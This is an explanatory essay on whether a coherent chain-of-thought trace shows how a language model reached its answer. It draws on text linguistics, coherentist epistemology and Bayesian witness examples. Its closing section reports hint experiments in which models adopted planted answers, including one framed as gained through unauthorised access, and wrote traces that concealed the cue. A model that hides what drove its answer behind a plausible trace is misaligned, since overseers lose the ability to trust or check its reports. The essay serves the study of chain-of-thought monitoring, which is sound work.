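# Can a Coherent Chain of Thought Be Trusted as Evidence of How a Model Reached Its Answer?

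## What a chain of thought is and what it could be evidence of

A chain of thought, which researchers also call a trace, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes down Pythagoras's theorem, finds that the third side is 13 centimetres, adds up the sides, and answers 30 centimetres. Models that write a trace get more hard problems right, especially in mathematics. The trace also reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and such a record would help people decide whether to rely on a model or find out why it went wrong. Whether a trace is such a record depends on what happens inside the model as it writes the text.

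### How a model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

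$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the network plus the step that chooses each token, and $\oplus$ means "append". The question, trace and answer form one growing sequence, and the model produces the trace in the same way as the answer.

What happens inside $M$ is arithmetic on lists of numbers. Almost all leading models are transformers, a type of network that, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) sets out, first turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and then refines that vector in a series of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector. One comes from attention, a mechanism that gathers information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The other comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In slightly simplified notation from *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*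 (2026), the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Every component contributes by addition, so *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) can treat the prediction as a sum of many components' outputs. The computation behind an answer is all the internal processing that causes it, including any use the network makes of tokens already in the sequence. None of this processing has the form of a sentence, and *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that such a parallel process limits how accurately any trace could represent it.

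A model has the same number of layers however hard the question is. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that the network cannot run a search that continues until it succeeds in a single pass, because it cannot add steps. The network can add steps by writing tokens. Once a figure that the last layer produced at one position is in the text, it becomes an input to the first layer at the next position. Later layers have no other route back to earlier ones, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The length required varies by model. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), most of eleven models needed written steps for multi-digit multiplication, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed them.

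Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory goes blank every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word, so anything they carry over has to be on the board. The comparison is good, but it understates how much information the model carries forward. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how attention at a new position reads the internal vectors of all the earlier positions, not just their words. As Levy and colleagues point out, the network could recompute everything in those vectors from the tokens, but the vectors can still contain a good deal that no token spells out. A network could in principle compute an answer while processing the question and use it fifty tokens later, even if the text in between is still laying out the problem.

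### Reasoning models and what their users see

The older way to obtain a trace is to ask for one, by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question or putting a few worked examples before it. Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, developers have trained models, called reasoning models, to write a long trace without being asked. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds no obvious difference in structure between reasoning models and earlier chat models. They differ in their training, which usually involves reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make sequences that earned a reward more likely. The reward often comes from a simple rule that checks the final answer.

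When training rewards only the correctness of the final answer, it shapes the trace only through the trace's contribution to that answer. Korbak and colleagues compare this to the way training shapes the network's internal vectors. Such training gives some reason to expect a reasoning model's traces to be useful, but not, by itself, to expect them to describe accurately how the model reached its answer. When a chat model writes a trace on request, however, the trace is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the model writes. Some developers also reward individual steps of a trace, which Korbak and colleagues warn might make it reflect the model's decisions less well.

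A trace is ordinary generated text. The programmer Armin Ronacher showed this in August 2026 with GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with public weights. Special marker tokens separate the model's reasoning from its answer, and a parser sends the two to different places.

Users of several commercial systems never see the raw chain of thought. OpenAI withheld it for o1, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called a big step backwards for developers who want transparency. OpenAI now gives developers a summary on request, but no raw tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. Anthropic made the thought process of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible, but according to its developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting now returns the raw trace, a different model writes the summary, and newer models return no reasoning text by default.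 How smoothly such a summary reads is primarily evidence about the model that wrote it.

### Four properties of one short trace

A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives 30 pens away. How many are left? Suppose that a model writes:

> Each box holds 12 pens, so 7 boxes hold 84 pens. The school gives away 30 of them. 84 − 30 = 54. So 54 pens are left.

The trace is coherent, meaning that its concepts and relations fit together so that a reader can make continuous sense of it. For example, "them" refers to the pens, and the 84 in the subtraction is the 84 from the first sentence. The trace is also valid, because each step follows logically from what precedes it, and plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing as an account of the answer. The four sentences don't show how faithful the trace is, which is how accurately it represents the computation that produced the answer.

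Coherence and validity are easy to confuse, and Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that existing work often treats one as part of the other. If 74 replaced 84 throughout the trace, and 44 replaced 54, the trace would be just as coherent, but its first line would contain a multiplication error. An argument can also fail when all its arithmetic is correct. In a worked example about two sisters and their chocolates in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), the subtraction 42 − 32 = 10 is right but is the wrong step for the question. The text still appears coherent because the numbers come from the question and every step builds on the one before. Deleting the first sentence of the original trace would have the opposite effect. The line "84 − 30 = 54" would remain valid, because a reader can deduce the 84 from the question, but the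 trace would no longer be coherent in Lee and Hockenmaier's sense, because the 84 would appear without explanation.

A correct final answer does not guarantee validity either. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the benchmark ProcessBench, where invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics problems. Plausibility is an even looser standard because it depends on the reader. A hurried reader may accept 7 × 12 = 74. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was right or the account is faithful.

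Three models could write the pen trace word for word but reach 54 in different ways. The first computes 84 while writing the opening sentence, then reads that figure back and subtracts 30. The second was trained on many copies of this exercise and retrieves 54 before writing the first word of the trace; it would still answer 54 if somebody changed the 84 to 94. The third takes 54 from an answer key that happened to be in its prompt and fills in steps that lead to it. Only the first trace is faithful, but no reader could tell this from the text, because all three traces are identical and so equally coherent, valid and plausible.

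An inconsistency in a trace can sometimes show that the text doesn't match the model's computation. Barez and colleagues give a version of the triangle problem in which the model writes that the third side is 16 and then, without comment, adds 13. Following the written steps would have given a different total, so something outside them must have supplied the 13. But a trace with no inconsistencies could still have come from any of the three pen models. A faulty argument doesn't show that a trace is unfaithful, either. If a model's network really does arrive at 74 for 7 × 12, subtracts 30 and answers 44, a trace with those steps is invalid but may accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

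The word "faithfulness" can confuse readers of this literature. Lee and Hockenmaier report that it most commonly means logical consistency between the generated text and the question or earlier steps, which is close to validity. Wang and colleagues find the same confusion and describe one study whose graders counted a trace as faithful when its answer and reasoning were both correct, a standard that all three pen models meet.

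### Plausible and faithful explanations

Research on chains of thought took the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which predates chain-of-thought prompting. The paper defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers kept conflating the two properties, often without naming either. They trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper. Later work still relies on their definition. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites it and adds that a fluent, coherent and persuasive explanation can fail to capture the computations behind the output.

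The explanations Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind were mostly heat maps, which mark the input words that mattered most, and sentences from a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. Such a generator learns to produce what a person would write, so its output tends to be plausible, but nothing in its training ties that output to the model it is supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

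Two of their recommendations apply directly to traces. The first is that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people cannot see the process it is supposed to match, and "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". The second is that an explanation's usefulness to readers should not be treated as a measure of its faithfulness either. They describe a fictional system whose heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps had anything to do with how the model worked.

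Jacovi and Goldberg also thought the field's standard for faithfulness was too strict. Any explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it departs from the model. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. This matters for traces because they leave out most of the arithmetic described above, so all of them would fail an all-or-nothing test.

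### A report or a working part

A trace could be evidence about the computation in the way that a witness's statement is evidence of which way a car turned. The statement played no part in the turn, and its value depends on whether the witness was in a position to know and whether such statements are usually accurate. To use a trace this way, we need reasons to think that this model's descriptions match its computation, and those reasons have to come from cases where someone has independently established what the computation was.

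Barez and colleagues cite one such case. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. They found some components that calculate the sum and others that work alongside them like a lookup table, for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Because this description came after the answer, the case bears more directly on models' accounts of themselves than on traces written before an answer. It still shows that a fluent, sensible report can describe a method the model didn't use.

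Figures on scratch paper are a different kind of evidence. Suppose someone multiplies 7 by 12, writes down 84, looks at it, and subtracts 30. An onlooker can learn something from the 84 about how the person reached 54, without trusting their honesty or memory, because the 84 helped produce the answer. Using a figure this way requires evidence that the answer depended on it. If the 84 were changed to 94 while the person was looking away, the answer should come out as 64. Nwadike and colleagues propose the same test for traces, which is to change a step that ought to affect the solution and see whether the output changes as it should. If it does, the answer depends on that step.

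An answer can depend on a written step even if that step doesn't describe how the answer was calculated. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term is calculated from all the earlier ones. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 needs every one of these numbers to reach 42, but the list doesn't explain how to calculate 42. They then imagine a program that adds 10 to each number when writing it and subtracts 10 when reading it back. Its list, 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, works just as well but misleads anyone who takes the numbers at face value. Whether language models do anything similar is an empirical question. Korbak and colleagues expect the words in current models' chains of thought to mostly keep their ordinary meanings, because these models learned to write from human text.

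A trace can also describe the computation correctly even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Barez and colleagues require both accurate description and dependence. They consider a trace faithful if its steps matter to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on those steps, and no critical cause is left out. Experiments on dependence can test the first two conditions, but a trace can meet both and still fail the third, which concerns the trace as a report. They add a fourth condition, soundness, which fits poorly with the others because they grant that a model may reason badly and still give a faithful account of its reasoning. The summaries that commercial systems display can only be reports. Anthropic states that the model doing the reasoning does not receive the summary, so the summary cannot have helped produce the answer.

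Many researchers rely on traces without asking which kind of evidence they have. Barez and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and it classified 21.7% as making central claims that require the trace to reflect the model's internal computation. The figure is rough because it rests on one model's reading of excerpts, but a practice anywhere near that common needs an argument to support it. The most natural argument for a reader is that the trace is coherent, so the model reached its answer that way.

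## What coherence in a text can and cannot establish

### Cohesion, coherence and the textual world

That argument rests on coherence, a property that linguists have studied closely. In *Introduction to Text Linguistics* (1981), Robert de Beaugrande and Wolfgang Dressler listed seven standards that make a run of sentences a text, starting with cohesion and coherence. *Coherence*, an entry in a handbook of narratology (the study of how stories work), still treats their book as an important and influential overview.

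Cohesion comes from words on the page that tie one sentence to the next, such as pronouns that point back, repeated nouns and connectives like "so". Coherence concerns concepts and their relations. In the pen trace, "them" is a cohesive tie to the pens. The idea that giving pens away leaves fewer of them relates an action to a quantity. This idea isn't stated in the trace, but the subtraction makes no sense without it.

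Cohesion usually helps coherence, but either can occur alone. The narratology entry repeats a well-known example from the linguists Brown and Yule, in which one member of a couple remarks on the doorbell and the other replies, "I'm in the bath." Nothing in the wording links the two remarks, yet the exchange is easy to follow. It is also easy to write a cohesive text that is incoherent: "The school bought pens. Pens contain ink. Squid produce ink. Squid live in the sea." Each sentence after the first repeats a word from the one before, but together they make no overall point.

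De Beaugrande and Dressler base coherence on what they call a continuity of senses. An expression has many potential meanings, and its sense is the knowledge it conveys in a given text. "Pen" can mean an enclosure for sheep, but the mention of boxes of twelve rules that out, and the remaining sense fits everything else in the trace. A text makes sense when a reader can find this continuity throughout. The text's concepts and relations form its textual world, which may or may not agree with what people accept as the real one. The textual world of the altered pen trace, which has 74 in place of 84, is coherent but false.

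Their examples of relations between concepts come from nursery rhymes. When Jack falls down and breaks his crown, the fall causes the injury. When the Queen of Hearts makes some tarts and the Knave steals them, her baking makes the theft possible but doesn't cause it, a relation de Beaugrande and Dressler call enablement. Old Mother Hubbard's purpose in going to the cupboard is to get her dog a bone. The rhyme about Jack joins its two events only with "and", so the reader has to infer that one caused the other.

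De Beaugrande and Dressler write that coherence results from what readers do with texts and is not merely a feature of the texts themselves. They illustrate this with the rhyme in which the King is in his counting house counting his money, the Queen is in the parlour eating bread and honey, and the Maid is in the garden hanging out the clothes. The rhyme contains three people, three places and three activities. Readers add that each person went to the place to do the activity, that the places belong to one palace, and that everything happens at about the same time. Some will also conclude that the King is greedy and the Maid hard-working. De Beaugrande and Dressler call this inferencing, which means using one's own knowledge to bring a textual world together.

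Readers of a trace do the same. Suppose that somebody asks a model which train Maya should catch for a meeting at five, and it writes:

> The meeting starts at 5:00. The 2:10 train takes two and a half hours. The station is across town from the office. She should take the 1:10.

Most people will find this sensible, but they have to fill in a lot themselves. They calculate that the 2:10 arrives at 4:40, and they assume that crossing town takes more than twenty minutes and that the 1:10 is about as fast as the 2:10. These are facts about Maya's afternoon, which readers could check with a timetable and a map. Many readers will also assume something about the model, that it considered the 2:10, noticed the problem with the journey across town, and rejected the train for that reason. Their basis for this, as for the King's greed, is that it would make sense of the order of the sentences.

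According to the narratology entry, readers attribute coherence to a text until the evidence against it is overwhelming. Parents who find messages in a baby's babbling are an extreme case. A reader's judgment that a trace "hangs together" therefore partly reflects the reader's own tendency to find coherence. Experiments are needed to determine how often this tendency misleads readers about models.

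A text can also be coherent locally, between neighbouring sentences, but not globally, across the whole text, and the reverse can also happen. A trace on the pen problem might work out that there are 84 pens, then that 84 pens at 2 euros each cost 168 euros, then that 168 euros is more than the school's budget. Each sentence follows from the one before, but the trace no longer addresses the question. Another trace might break off mid-calculation and switch to a different method, yet stay on one question until it reaches an answer. Global failures are harder to notice in a trace of several thousand words, because a reader has to remember a figure from the first page to see that it has changed by the tenth.

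The narratology entry distinguishes a minimal standard of coherence, which requires the whole sequence to make sense, from a maximal one, which requires every part to be indispensable. Few long narratives meet the maximal standard. A chain of thought that met it would show only that every sentence is necessary to the text, and the model might still have reached its answer without most of them.

### When agreement makes statements likelier to be true

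Philosophers use "coherence" in a "bewildering variety of ways" (Worsnip's encyclopedic survey, *Coherence*). The relevant sense here is mutual support. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gives the example of three dubious witnesses to a robbery. The first says that John was at the scene, the second that he has a gun, and the third that he moved a large sum into his bank account soon afterwards. No statement follows logically from the other two, but each becomes more probable if the others are true, and together they would make most people fairly confident that John did it.

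Philosophers called coherentists hold that this kind of fit is what justifies beliefs in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out two old objections. If coherence is purely internal to a system of beliefs, it is hard to see how it could be evidence about the world outside the system. And for any coherent system, there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. The pen traces with 84 and with 74 are a small example of the second problem.

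In a 1946 book, C. I. Lewis gave the most influential account of what coherence can do. He imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report alone might count for little. But there are very many false stories a witness could tell, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if several witnesses told the same one. Their agreement can therefore make the story highly probable. Lewis insisted that each report must already carry some weight of its own. The details of a novel or a daydream may fit together perfectly, but in his view this does not give them "the slightest weight" as fact. Olsson adds that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality.

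Laurence BonJour, who published the best-known modern defence of coherentism in 1985, thought Lewis's own example refuted this last requirement. He argued that as long as the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if each report was initially more likely to be false than true.

Probability theory helps to settle what divides them. Let $A$ be the claim that a particular suspect is guilty, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two witnesses' reports that $A$ is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

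$$\frac{P(A\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,A)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\neg A)}$$

The left side is the odds of guilt after both reports, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before them. Each of the other two fractions is the probability of one report if the suspect is guilty, divided by its probability if the suspect is innocent. If that fraction is 1, the report doesn't change the odds.

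If a report has no credibility of its own, the witness was just as likely to make it whether or not the suspect is guilty, so its fraction is 1. If the witnesses are also independent, earlier reports don't change the later fractions. The product is then 1 however many witnesses agree, so their agreement is no evidence of guilt. This is the core of a proof that Olsson published in 2002, following an earlier argument by Michael Huemer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that on these terms Lewis was provably right. A witness who merely repeats the first report will also name the suspect whether or not the suspect is guilty, so the last fraction is again 1. So for agreement to add evidence, each statement needs some credibility of its own, and later statements need some independence from earlier ones.

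Suppose there are ten suspects, all equally likely to be guilty. Each witness names the right one with probability 0.3, and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine, so a witness names any particular innocent suspect with probability 0.7 ÷ 9, or about 0.078. A witness is then 0.3 ÷ 0.078, or about 3.86, times as likely to name a given suspect if that suspect is guilty. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 9. One report raises them to 3 to 7, a probability of 0.30. A second independent report naming the same suspect multiplies the odds by 3.86 again, bringing the probability to about 0.62. If the second witness simply copied the first, the probability stays at 0.30.

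| Reports naming the same suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| One | 0.30 |
| Two, independent | 0.62 |
| Three, independent | 0.86 |
| Two, the second always a copy | 0.30 |
| Two, the second a copy half the time | 0.34 |
| Twenty, independent, each witness right with probability 0.1 | 0.10 |

The figures also support part of BonJour's position, since two witnesses who are each wrong 70% of the time are more likely right than wrong when they agree. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), reads BonJour as making this point. On that reading, a report lacks credibility when it leaves the claim no more probable than not, whereas in Olsson's proof it lacks credibility when it leaves the probability unchanged, so the two positions are compatible. BonJour's further claim about habitual liars holds only if the liars still name the guilty suspect more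 often than chance would. If each witness were right only 5% of the time, two agreeing reports would lower the probability of guilt from 0.10 to about 0.02.

Roche also argues that not knowing whether a source is reliable differs from knowing that it is useless. Suppose a witness is as likely to be someone who always tells the truth as someone who always lies. With ten suspects, one report from this witness raises the probability that the named suspect is guilty from 0.1 to 0.5, because a liar has nine false names to choose from. To be useless in the proof's sense, the witness would have to be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

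Huemer later rejected this argument because he doubted that its two conditions express what people ordinarily mean by independence and lack of credibility. The encyclopedia's reply is that these are the standard definitions, and that changing them saves coherentism only by separating it from how people normally apply probability theory. Another response is to question whether probability is the right framework. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) examines the same results using a model in which coherence depends on how well hypotheses explain one another. These disputes about the justification of beliefs in general are unresolved, but they don't give anyone a reason to count a copied report twice.

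### Better stories and less probable ones

Even with good witnesses, a more coherent story is not always more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued this in 1994 with a detective story. A detective has strong evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, including testimony from several credible eyewitnesses. Another credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the other witness must have seen. The detective's beliefs now fit together much better, but there are more of them, and so more that could be wrong. Klein and Warfield concluded that a set of beliefs can become more coherent while becoming less likely to be entirely true.

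There are two good replies. Merricks, in *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995), objects that the aim is to have true beliefs, not a system free of false ones. Adding the twin can make the belief that Dunnit is guilty more probable, even if it makes the whole list less likely to be entirely true. Olsson objects that Klein and Warfield calculated the probabilities of bare propositions, when the question is about propositions that somebody believes or has reported. The claim about the twin comes with its own evidence, and once that evidence is included, the longer story can be more probable than the shorter one.

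Olsson's reply works much less well for a trace. In the faulty triangle trace from the previous section, the model wrote that the third side was 16 but then added 13. A further sentence, "The 16 was a slip; the side is 13", would make the trace more coherent. But the detective had to find evidence of a twin, whereas the model would produce its explanation by the same process that produced the mismatch, with the mismatch already in its context. The explanation might accurately describe a slip, but it might equally be what usually follows such a mismatch in a text.

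A more damaging result is that coherence has no fixed exchange rate with probability even when every source is independent and somewhat credible. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), give a formula that makes this visible. Let $a_0$ be the prior probability that every statement in a story is true, and let $a_i$ be the prior probability that exactly $i$ of its $n$ statements are false. Let $x$ be how likely a source is to report a statement when it is false, divided by how likely it is to report it when it is true. After all the reports are in, the probability that the whole story is true is

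$$P^*=\frac{a_0}{a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2+\dots+a_nx^n}$$

Coherence makes a difference only when $x$ is between 0 and 1. When $x$ is 0, the sources never report a falsehood, so $P^*$ is 1 however well the story fits together. When $x$ is 1, the sources are no better than chance, so $P^*$ stays at $a_0$.

Two invented stories each contain three statements and have a prior probability of 0.1 of being wholly true. The first has a probability of 0.1 of containing exactly one false statement and 0.8 of containing exactly two. The second has a probability of 0.3 of containing exactly one false statement and 0.6 of containing three. With good sources, at $x = 0.1$, the probability of being wholly true rises to 0.85 for the first story and 0.77 for the second. With poorer sources, at $x = 0.5$, the order reverses, with 0.29 for the first and 0.31 for the second. Which story is more probable therefore depends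 on the quality of the sources, so no coherence score based only on the stories' content can always identify the more probable one. Bovens and Hartmann develop this into a general result in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006), and Olsson proved a related one by a different method.

Bovens and Hartmann still count one story as more coherent than another if it does better at every level of reliability, but they leave pairs like the two above unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports computer simulations in which, for nearly all the established measures, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases. According to Schubert and Olsson (2013), in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*, experiments suggest that jurors facing a mass of conflicting evidence base their verdict on the most coherent account of events. Unlike readers of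 a chain of thought, jurors hear from several people.

### Why the sentences of a trace resemble copied reports

A single model writes the whole trace and generates each sentence from all the earlier ones, so the sentences are not independent of one another. Bovens and Hartmann describe two ways in which witnesses can fail to be independent, using a murder in which one source reports a butler's jacket, another a kitchen knife, and a third the butler's affair with the victim's wife. The sources may have made up the story together. Or they may all have seen only the jacket, and two of them guessed the rest and reported their guesses. In either case, the fit between the three reports does not make the story more credible. Bovens and Hartmann define independent sources as ones that learn what they report only by observing it, without being influenced by the other reports or the facts behind those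 reports.

The sentences of a trace fail this test by design. After the model has written "84 − 30 = 54", the sentence "So 54 pens are left" is almost certain to follow, whether or not 54 is correct. Its fraction in the equation for two witnesses is therefore very close to 1, and a reader who becomes more confident because the two sentences agree is counting one report twice.

Some later sentences do more than copy earlier ones. A model may check its work by adding 30 back to 54 and dividing by 12, and an error in the original multiplication may not recur in the division. The check is partly independent, like the witness who copies only half the time and raises the probability of guilt from 0.30 to 0.34. It may be weaker evidence than that witness's testimony, because the result that would confirm the answer is already in the model's context.

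A derivation can establish its conclusion without independent witnesses. If the question states the numbers correctly and every step is valid, 54 is the right answer, and a reader can confirm this without knowing who or what wrote the lines. But the validity of the steps only supports the claim about pens. It doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

The textual world of the pen trace contains a school, seven boxes and some pens, but no neural network. Even if the trace's coherence made its statements more probable, it would support only the claims that the boxes hold 84 pens and that 54 are left. That the model reached 54 by multiplying and then subtracting is a different claim, which a trace usually doesn't include. A trace can include phrases such as "I multiplied first", but these are more text from the same source.

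Each sentence could still be indirect evidence about the computation. "So 7 boxes hold 84 pens" supports the claim that the model multiplied to the extent that the model would be less likely to write it if it had not multiplied. For an exercise this familiar, the difference in likelihood may be tiny. A model that retrieved 54 from memory and one that took it from an answer key would both write the same line, because written solutions to such exercises usually include it. As evidence about the computation, then, the sentences have little individual credibility and little independence, and the witness calculation needs both.

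Parts of a trace can come from outside the model and provide an independent check on what it writes. Many models can call tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, and software inserts the result into the sequence. If the model has already written 84 and the calculator then returns 84, two different processes have arrived at the same figure. If the model writes 84 only after reading the calculator's output, it has merely copied the figure. The check also depends on the input. If the problem is 7 × 12 and the model enters 7 × 13, the calculator will return the correct answer to the wrong problem. The figures in the user's question also come from outside the model, so a trace that misquotes them conflicts with something other than the model's own text.

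Separate samples are another source of evidence. Because the choice of tokens is usually partly random, asking a model the same question ten times, with no run seeing the others, can produce different traces. This is similar to the case in Huemer's *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, where an investigator interviews two witnesses separately. If nine of the ten runs answer 54, a chance slip in one run is a poor explanation for that answer. But all ten runs share the same network, training and prompt. If training introduced an error about the problem, the runs will tend to repeat it, much as ten people who read the same mistaken newspaper report would. Asking a person or a model with different training removes some of this dependence.

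Agreement between samples is mainly evidence that the answer is correct, and is weaker evidence that the model reached it by the reasoning shown. If the prompt contains the answer key, ten runs may all copy 54 from it and still show the multiplication, so none of the traces would be faithful. Tool outputs have a similar limitation. A calculator confirms that 7 × 12 is 84 but doesn't show whether the model used that result.

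### How far coherence should move a reader

What remains is the coherence of the trace as a whole, treated as a single piece of evidence about its faithfulness. The question is how much more often faithful traces are coherent than unfaithful ones. The following figures are illustrative, not measurements, and for simplicity they treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Before reading a trace, someone gives it a probability of 0.6 of being faithful. A faithful trace turns out coherent with probability 0.98, and an unfaithful one with probability 0.93. Both figures are high because a language model learns to continue text sensibly, and it does so whatever produced the answer. By Bayes' rule,

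$$P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{coherent})=\frac{0.6\times0.98}{0.6\times0.98+0.4\times0.93}=\frac{0.588}{0.960}\approx0.61$$

Out of a thousand such traces, 600 are faithful, and 588 of those are coherent. Of the 400 unfaithful ones, 372 are coherent. A reader who keeps only the coherent traces ends up with 960, of which 61% are faithful, up from 60%.

The 40 discarded traces are much more informative. Only 12 are faithful, so incoherence lowers the probability of faithfulness from 0.6 to 0.3. Coherence is weaker evidence because nearly all traces are coherent, whether faithful or not. Incoherence is rare and, on these figures, 3.5 times as likely in an unfaithful trace as in a faithful one. Olsson similarly argues that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to reconsider our beliefs, even though coherence proves little.

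The size of the effect depends almost entirely on the 0.93, the share of unfaithful traces that are coherent. If only half of unfaithful traces were coherent, a coherent trace would have a probability of about 0.75 of being faithful, and if only a fifth were, about 0.88. A charitable reader who fills every gap, as most people do with Maya's trains, might judge 99.5% of faithful traces coherent and 98.5% of unfaithful ones. For that reader, judging a trace coherent raises the probability that it is faithful only from 0.6 to about 0.602. A stricter reader, who checks that each figure is the one the earlier lines produced and that the trace never relies on something it hasn't stated, will catch some unfaithful traces that a quick reading would miss.

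Coherence is also stronger evidence when it is harder to fake. A trace that has to match a calculator's outputs, a database's records and the details of an unusual question can go wrong in many more ways than one that only has to be consistent with itself. Some tasks are too hard for a model to answer without writing intermediate results. On those tasks, it is difficult for a model to produce a coherent trace with the correct answer without using the results it writes down. On an easy problem like the one about seven boxes of pens, it could produce such a trace in almost any way.

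The 0.98 could also be too high, possibly by enough to reverse the conclusion. Real problem-solving often includes false starts, abandoned ideas and jumps that the solver never explains. If only 85% of faithful traces were coherent, while the figure for unfaithful traces stayed at 93%, coherence would be weak evidence against faithfulness, lowering the probability that a trace is faithful from 0.6 to about 0.58. Nobody can work out which figures apply to a given model just by reading its traces more carefully, because estimating either one requires knowing from some other source which traces were faithful.

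## Experiments that change the prompt

### How the hint test works

Researchers can investigate what caused an answer without relying on the trace by adding a cue to the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably helped produce it. This deliberately recreates the case of the third pen model, which took 54 from an answer key in its prompt.

Suppose the pen problem becomes a multiple-choice question, with 44, 54, 64 and 114 as options A to D. The researchers first ask it plainly, and the model writes a trace and answers B. They then ask it again with an extra line, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model still answers B, or moves to A or D, they set the case aside. If it moves to C, they keep the case and check whether the new trace mentions the professor. Over many questions, this gives

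$$\text{mention rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the planted answer whose trace mentions the cue}}{\text{all switches to the planted answer}}$$

Papers usually call this figure the faithfulness rate, although it covers only one cause of the answer. Planting a wrong answer gives a clearer test, because a model that switches to the right answer might have solved the problem on its own at the second attempt.

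Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, testing GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The traces contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the ordering.

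A pattern in the order of options is a subtle cue, and a model might respond to it without having any information about it that could appear in the chain of thought. This explanation for why a chain of thought omits the cue is less plausible when the prompt states the planted answer outright.

### Reasoning models and planted answers

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or made-up metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling. In one, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave the answer, and let the model decide whether to use it.

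On average across all hint types, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of prompts that included the unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

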